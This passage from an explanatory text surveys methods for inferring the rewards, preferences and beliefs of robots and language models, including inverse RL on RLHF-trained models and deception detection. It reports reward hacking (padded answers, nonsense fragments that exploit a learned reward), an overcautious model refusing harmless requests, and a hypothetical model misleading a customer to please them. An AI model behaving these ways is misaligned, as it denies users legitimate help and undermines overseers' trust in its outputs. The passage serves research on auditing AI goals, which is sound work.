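The method often proposed environments where the current reward failed, although it didn't search for failures. This makes sense because an environment is informative when plausible rewards favour different behaviour from the car, and the current reward is more likely to be wrong in such an environment. Some of the failures were near misses that broke none of the researchers' rules, so a search for violations would not have found them.

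The method could find the problem with lava before the robot was deployed, but only if the simulator could generate lava. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet later. A designer who forgot lava when she wrote the reward may also have forgotten it when she built the simulator.

### What if people don't answer as the robot expects?

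The expected gain depends on the robot's model of how people answer. If that model is wrong, a useless or misleading question can look like the best one.

Suppose the designer doesn't notice the lava in the picture of the two routes and always picks the shorter one. Her answer carries no information about lava, but the robot still expects to gain 0.92 bits from it. A question about grass, which she would answer properly, has an expected gain of only 0.21 bits. So the robot asks about lava, and when she picks the short route, it becomes 98% sure that lava is harmless. If it asks again, the odds that lava is harmless rise to about 3,000 to 1.

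The robot can't foresee this by calculating the expected gain, which is never negative under its own model. It also can't find the mistake by checking whether its entropy has fallen, because entropy measures confidence, not accuracy. Mindermann and colleagues found this when the true reward included interactions between features but the robot considered only weighted sums. Its entropy fell low while its regret stayed high. Similarly, Freedman and colleagues found that robots tended to become overconfident when they assumed a demonstrator had fewer options than she did, provided both sets included the best option.

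A robot that assumes the wrong value of β can choose the wrong questions. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were careless with demonstrations and careful with comparisons, it was particularly important to use the right values to choose the questions. When they simulated people who were worse at everything than the robot assumed, but best at demonstrations, it was very important to interpret the answers correctly. In their study with real people, fitting β helped most when the robot chose its own questions.

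People may also answer in order to teach. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and is learning whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person just walking somewhere might take either route, but a person trying to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts at even odds on whether the grass is forbidden, then sees her take the pavement. If it assumes that she is just walking, it becomes 67% confident that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes that she is teaching, it becomes certain. A robot that assumes teaching would therefore expect one bit from her demonstration, but a person who is just walking provides only 0.31 bits on average. If she is just walking and the grass is allowed, she will take the pavement half the time, and this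 robot will become certain that the grass is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakenly takes a teacher's actions literally does at least as well as one that mistakenly looks for lessons in the actions of someone who isn't teaching. The proof assumes that the person and the robot share a goal, and that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. When the person isn't teaching, no robot can do better than the literal one, because the literal robot has the right model of that person.

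Milli and Dragan also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through grids with safe and dangerous tiles. The researchers who ran it had told some participants that a learner would see their demonstration, and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. Even with these participants, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference wasn't significant. Milli and Dragan found evidence that people vary in how much they teach, which hurts the robot that expects teaching more than it hurts the literal one. Estimating how much each person teaches didn't help. As with the planners that Shah and colleagues trained, a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't necessarily infer their rewards better.

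The robot can check its answer model by asking questions whose answers it already knows. For example, it could tell the designer to pretend that lava is terrible and then ask her to compare the two routes. If she still picks the short one, she may not have seen the lava. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β in a similar way. But a robot that only maximises expected information about the true reward would never ask such a question, because under its own model the answer gives zero bits of information about that reward.

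## Can these methods show what a trained AI system is pursuing?

A language model is in some ways easier to study than the courier. An observer can give it the same prompt a thousand times, or change one word and try again, and can often compare it with the version from before training. Sometimes the observer also has the reward function used in training and can check the inferred reward against it.

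The prompt serves as the state, and the model's text serves as the action. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats each exchange as a complete decision with one prompt, one text and one reward. No further steps follow, so the observer can't get the discount factor or the dynamics wrong. This suits single answers better than tasks that a model works on for hours.

### What the comparison with the original model reveals

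In RLHF, developers usually reward a model for its texts but penalise it for drifting away from the original model. If training fully succeeds, the result is

P_trained(text | prompt) = P_original(text | prompt) × exp(R / b) / Z

where R is the reward for the text, b is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/b in place of β, except that it starts from the original model's habits. Solving for the reward gives

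R = b log(P_trained / P_original) + b log Z

Suppose the original model answers a question politely 50% of the time, curtly 30% and rudely 20%. After training, the figures are 70%, 28% and 2%. With b = 1, the polite answer's reward must exceed the rude one's by log(0.7/0.5) − log(0.02/0.2) ≈ 2.64. Because Z is unknown, the rewards for each prompt can be inferred only up to an added constant, so the observer can't tell whether a polite answer to this question earned more than a polite answer to another.

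The formula gives a reward for any two models, regardless of how the second was made. If the developers had made the second model polite by training it to copy polite letters, without using any reward, the observer would still calculate 2.64.

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so researchers estimate the ratio from samples. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a network one response from the trained model and four from the original, and trains it to pick out the trained model's response. Z is the same for all five, so it cancels. Bou and colleagues compare one text from each model, as does *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025).

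All three methods therefore learn to recognise which model wrote a text. In the toxicity experiments by Bou and colleagues, only about 12 to 26% of the original models' texts were toxic, even on high-risk prompts, so in many pairs neither text is toxic. The method still treats the trained model's text as better. If training also made the model's sentences shorter, the inferred reward may favour short sentences.

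### Does a narrower answer mean a more accurate one?

Bou and colleagues trained language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the texts. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of features taken from the model's representation of a text. They started with a broad prior over the weights and updated it in five rounds.

For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, the posterior was far narrower after five rounds than after one. The log determinant of its covariance matrix, a measure of its spread, fell from −196 to −897. But the inferred reward was no better at picking the trained model's text from a pair, which it did 75.2% of the time after five rounds and 76.0% after one. It did get somewhat better at telling toxic texts from non-toxic ones.

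The method may also exaggerate the contraction, because it approximates the posterior as if the weights were independent. Suppose swear words and exclamation marks always appear together. The data then determine only the sum of their two weights. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the approximation can give a posterior variance of 0.01 when the correct figure is about 0.5, so the observer would wrongly think he knew both weights.

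The spread of the inferred reward is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar texts. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the reward's variance identified the affected outputs fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88. (AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) A toxicity classifier alone scored 0.55 to 0.58. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, but modelling the reward as a weighted sum of features produces much of that correlation automatically.

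Patel and colleagues narrow the answer in another way. They look for failures, which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally, and require the reward to score the trained model's text higher by a larger margin in these pairs. They prove that the stricter requirements shrink the set of rewards that satisfy them all.

But a smaller set can exclude the true reward. Suppose the original model happens to write a kinder reply than the trained one. The true reward ranks the original's reply higher, so the method counts the pair as a failure and pushes the inferred reward harder in the wrong direction.

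The results for Pythia-410M, another small model, suggest that this matters. The distance in the table is a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 2. Two unrelated sets of scores would typically be about 1.4 apart.

| Method | AUC for preferred texts | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard max-margin IRL | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Standard max-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Max-margin, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
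| Max-entropy, failures found with toxicity labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Max-margin, failures found without labels | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Max-entropy, failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version with the best AUC was further from the true reward than either standard method. Patel and colleagues write that it came closest, but their figures contradict this. Toxicity labels did bring the inferred reward closer to the true one, but an auditor who can already label texts by the true objective has much less need to infer it.

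### Training a new model on the inferred reward

A more demanding test is to train the original model again on the inferred reward and see whether it turns out the same. When Bou and colleagues did this with the reward from the first round, the new model exploited it by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. Models trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is better evidence that the later rounds improved the reward than the contraction is.

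Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on SmolLM2-360M. Toxicity fell to about 6% with their reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

Beigi and colleagues tested their method on Llama-2-7B, which they trained with five different reward models in turn. The inferred rewards ranked responses much as the real ones did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. (Their introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but their table gives it as the maximum.) They then trained new models on the inferred rewards and used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with those of the originally trained models. The new models won 45.8 to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would be an even split.

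The inferred reward led to a win rate of 48.1%, compared with 38.5% for plain imitation. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the trained model's responses without fitting a separate reward, did slightly better than the inferred reward, at 49.6%. So reproducing the behaviour doesn't require an explicit reward, but Beigi and colleagues wanted one because they could break it into parts.

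They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each response by a few active features, to split the inferred reward into thousands of small contributions. They then looked for features that contributed unusually much to the reward on known examples of reward hacking. Suppose a feature for repeating the question adds 0.9 on hacked responses but normally adds 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2. It would be flagged because it is three standard deviations above normal and their threshold is two. A feature for answering the question might add 2.0 on the same responses, but it wouldn't count as a sign of hacking because it normally adds 1.9.

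For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, this method identified 22 suspect features, including ones for padding, restatement and unnecessary caveats. In another test, on an overcautious model, penalising the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the model still refused harmful ones. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so it is poorly suited to kinds that nobody has thought of.

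In these three studies, the inferred rewards clearly predict differences between the trained and original models. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, they also resemble the training reward, at least on similar prompts, though the researchers don't claim to recover it exactly. The results from Patel and colleagues are weaker evidence that the training reward can be recovered, because better prediction sometimes came with a less accurate reward.

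None of these methods establishes the model's own goal. Suppose developers train two models on English prompts, and one learns to avoid insults while the other learns to avoid a list of English words. Their outputs could be identical in every test above, and an observer would infer the same reward for both. If a user wrote in Welsh, only the first would still avoid insults. The observer would find the difference only by testing another language. The studies also used models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

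### Asking a model what it prefers

Another approach is to ask the model to choose between possible states of the world. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

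P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the first outcome 84% of the time.

A single set of utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict some behaviour outside the forced choices, but far from all of it.

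They found that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by fitting the utility of N lives as a × ln N + b for each country. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is exp(difference in b / a). A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference in b of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 0.46 when a = 0.2. So a high rate could mean that the model's choices depend strongly on nationality, or that they hardly depend on the number of lives.

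The answers may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair in both orders and average the results. A model that always answers "A" then appears indifferent. This is better than recording a false preference, but it isn't evidence that the model is indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) runs this check separately on 30 models, and argues that a choice that flips with the order or labels of the options isn't a preference.

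A model's preferences seem to depend more on the purpose of the text it is writing than on the exact wording of its instructions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests preferences between countries in contexts such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Repeating all 63,000 choices for Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased instructions shifted its preferences far less than changing the context did. A utility function fitted in one context may therefore be stable under rewording and still fail to describe the same model in another context.

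Even in a fixed context, a single ranking may not explain a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open-weight models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. They tested whether the choices fit a single ranking with the same amount of noise for each item. If they did, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Every model broke this rule on every task more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order fixed.

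This doesn't by itself refute the Thurstonian model, which lets some outcomes be noisier than others. If C's utility varies a lot, A might beat B 99% of the time and C only 63% of the time, even though A's average utility is further above C's than above B's. But the model can't produce true cycles, and Chawla and colleagues found some. When GPT-OSS-20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it tended to choose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

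They suggest that the model switches between several consistent rankings. If it uses each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time, it chooses A over B two times out of three, and does the same for B over C and C over A. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotopes.

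Each ranking is not necessarily a separate set of values, since several models also needed more than one ranking for plain facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one. This presumably reflects confusion about Denver's size rather than competing goals. Moral choices that vary in the same way could also come from confusion.

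### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows a system's goal might be unable to predict what it would do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much the observer could predict under three favourable assumptions: the system acts on some causal model of the world, it chooses whatever it expects to give the most utility, and its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where it has been observed. The paper calls this last condition grounding.

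In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its goal is for patients to recover. In training, 40 of every 100 patients have controlled blood pressure. The hospital then introduces a second drug that controls everyone's blood pressure. The table shows what the AI could believe about how many patients recover.

| Patients | Number | Recover on treatment A | Recover on treatment B |
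|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure already under control | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Blood pressure controlled by the new drug | 60 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 60 |
| All | 100 | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

The first row comes from observation, but the second is unknown because nobody has seen those 60 patients with their blood pressure under control. The AI might expect B to save 80 more patients than A, or 40 fewer, and either belief fits everything it did in training. So even an observer who knows the AI's goal exactly can't rule out either treatment.

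He could rule out A if B's observed lead were larger than the number of unfamiliar patients. Suppose 90 patients already had their blood pressure under control, and 80 of them recovered on B but only 20 on A. Ten unfamiliar patients couldn't make up a difference of 60. Observing the AI in more environments also helps, because it leaves fewer cases unobserved.

Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong (a total variation distance of up to 0.1), B's expected lead could be anywhere from −55 to +88. The paper also considers an AI that pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90% of the time when that measure shows that a patient is healthy. The guaranteed range is then −64 to +82. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, but not what, behaviour in training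 rules out nothing.

Like the theorems about new dynamics, these bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, including far-fetched ones. An observer who knows more about how blood pressure affects recovery can narrow the bounds, but only if there is reason to think that the AI's model has the same structure. The AI's past choices alone may not provide that reason.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

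If behaviour does not show what a system believes, researchers can try to read its beliefs from its internal activity. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B to move through grids with walls to a goal square. The prompt included the whole map, so the researchers knew both the assigned goal and the best moves.

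The model's moves became less accurate on larger grids and in denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. It also fetched a key whenever it needed one to open a door. An agent with limited skill would behave roughly this way if it were trying to reach the goal.

However, the model sometimes moved towards a useless key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key on 17% of walks, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. If it would otherwise have used both routes equally, an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer that the key gave it a reward of about 0.72. Arghal and colleagues instead suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress, since the two usually go together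 in games.

To test whether the model's wrong moves came from mistaken beliefs about the map or from not pursuing the goal, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. They then calculated the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but using an inaccurate map.

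That figure needs some caution because one or two of the four possible moves are optimal at a typical square, so even an unrelated map would make some mistakes look sensible. Over all moves, the real grid matched the model's choices better than the reconstructed one did. Changing the activations in a single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so the network may have found information that the model doesn't use in that form.

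The researchers could run this experiment because they had set the goal themselves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why the problem is harder when nobody has set the goal. As with the tennis players, an observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its beliefs from its actions. We can guess what animals want, since most want to eat, escape and mate, but we are unsure of both the desires and the beliefs of language models, which makes any interpretation of their behaviour "very underdetermined".

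Suppose a model tells a customer that a discontinued product is still on sale. It may be trying to help and believe that the shop still stocks the product, or it may know the truth and be trying to please the customer. To find out which, an observer could tell the model that the product is gone, but Smith and colleagues point out that a new prompt may change what the model believes, or lead it to play a role, instead of revealing what it believed before. If the model only writes text, the observer also can't compare what it says with what it does.

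Smith and colleagues suggest that models which take actions may be easier to interpret. If the same model could place orders, and it told the customer that the product was available while ordering a substitute from the warehouse, the observer would have some evidence that it knew its statement was false, but would still have to rule out a simple error in using the ordering system. They also warn that several descriptions of a system's beliefs may predict its behaviour equally well, with no further fact about which one is correct.
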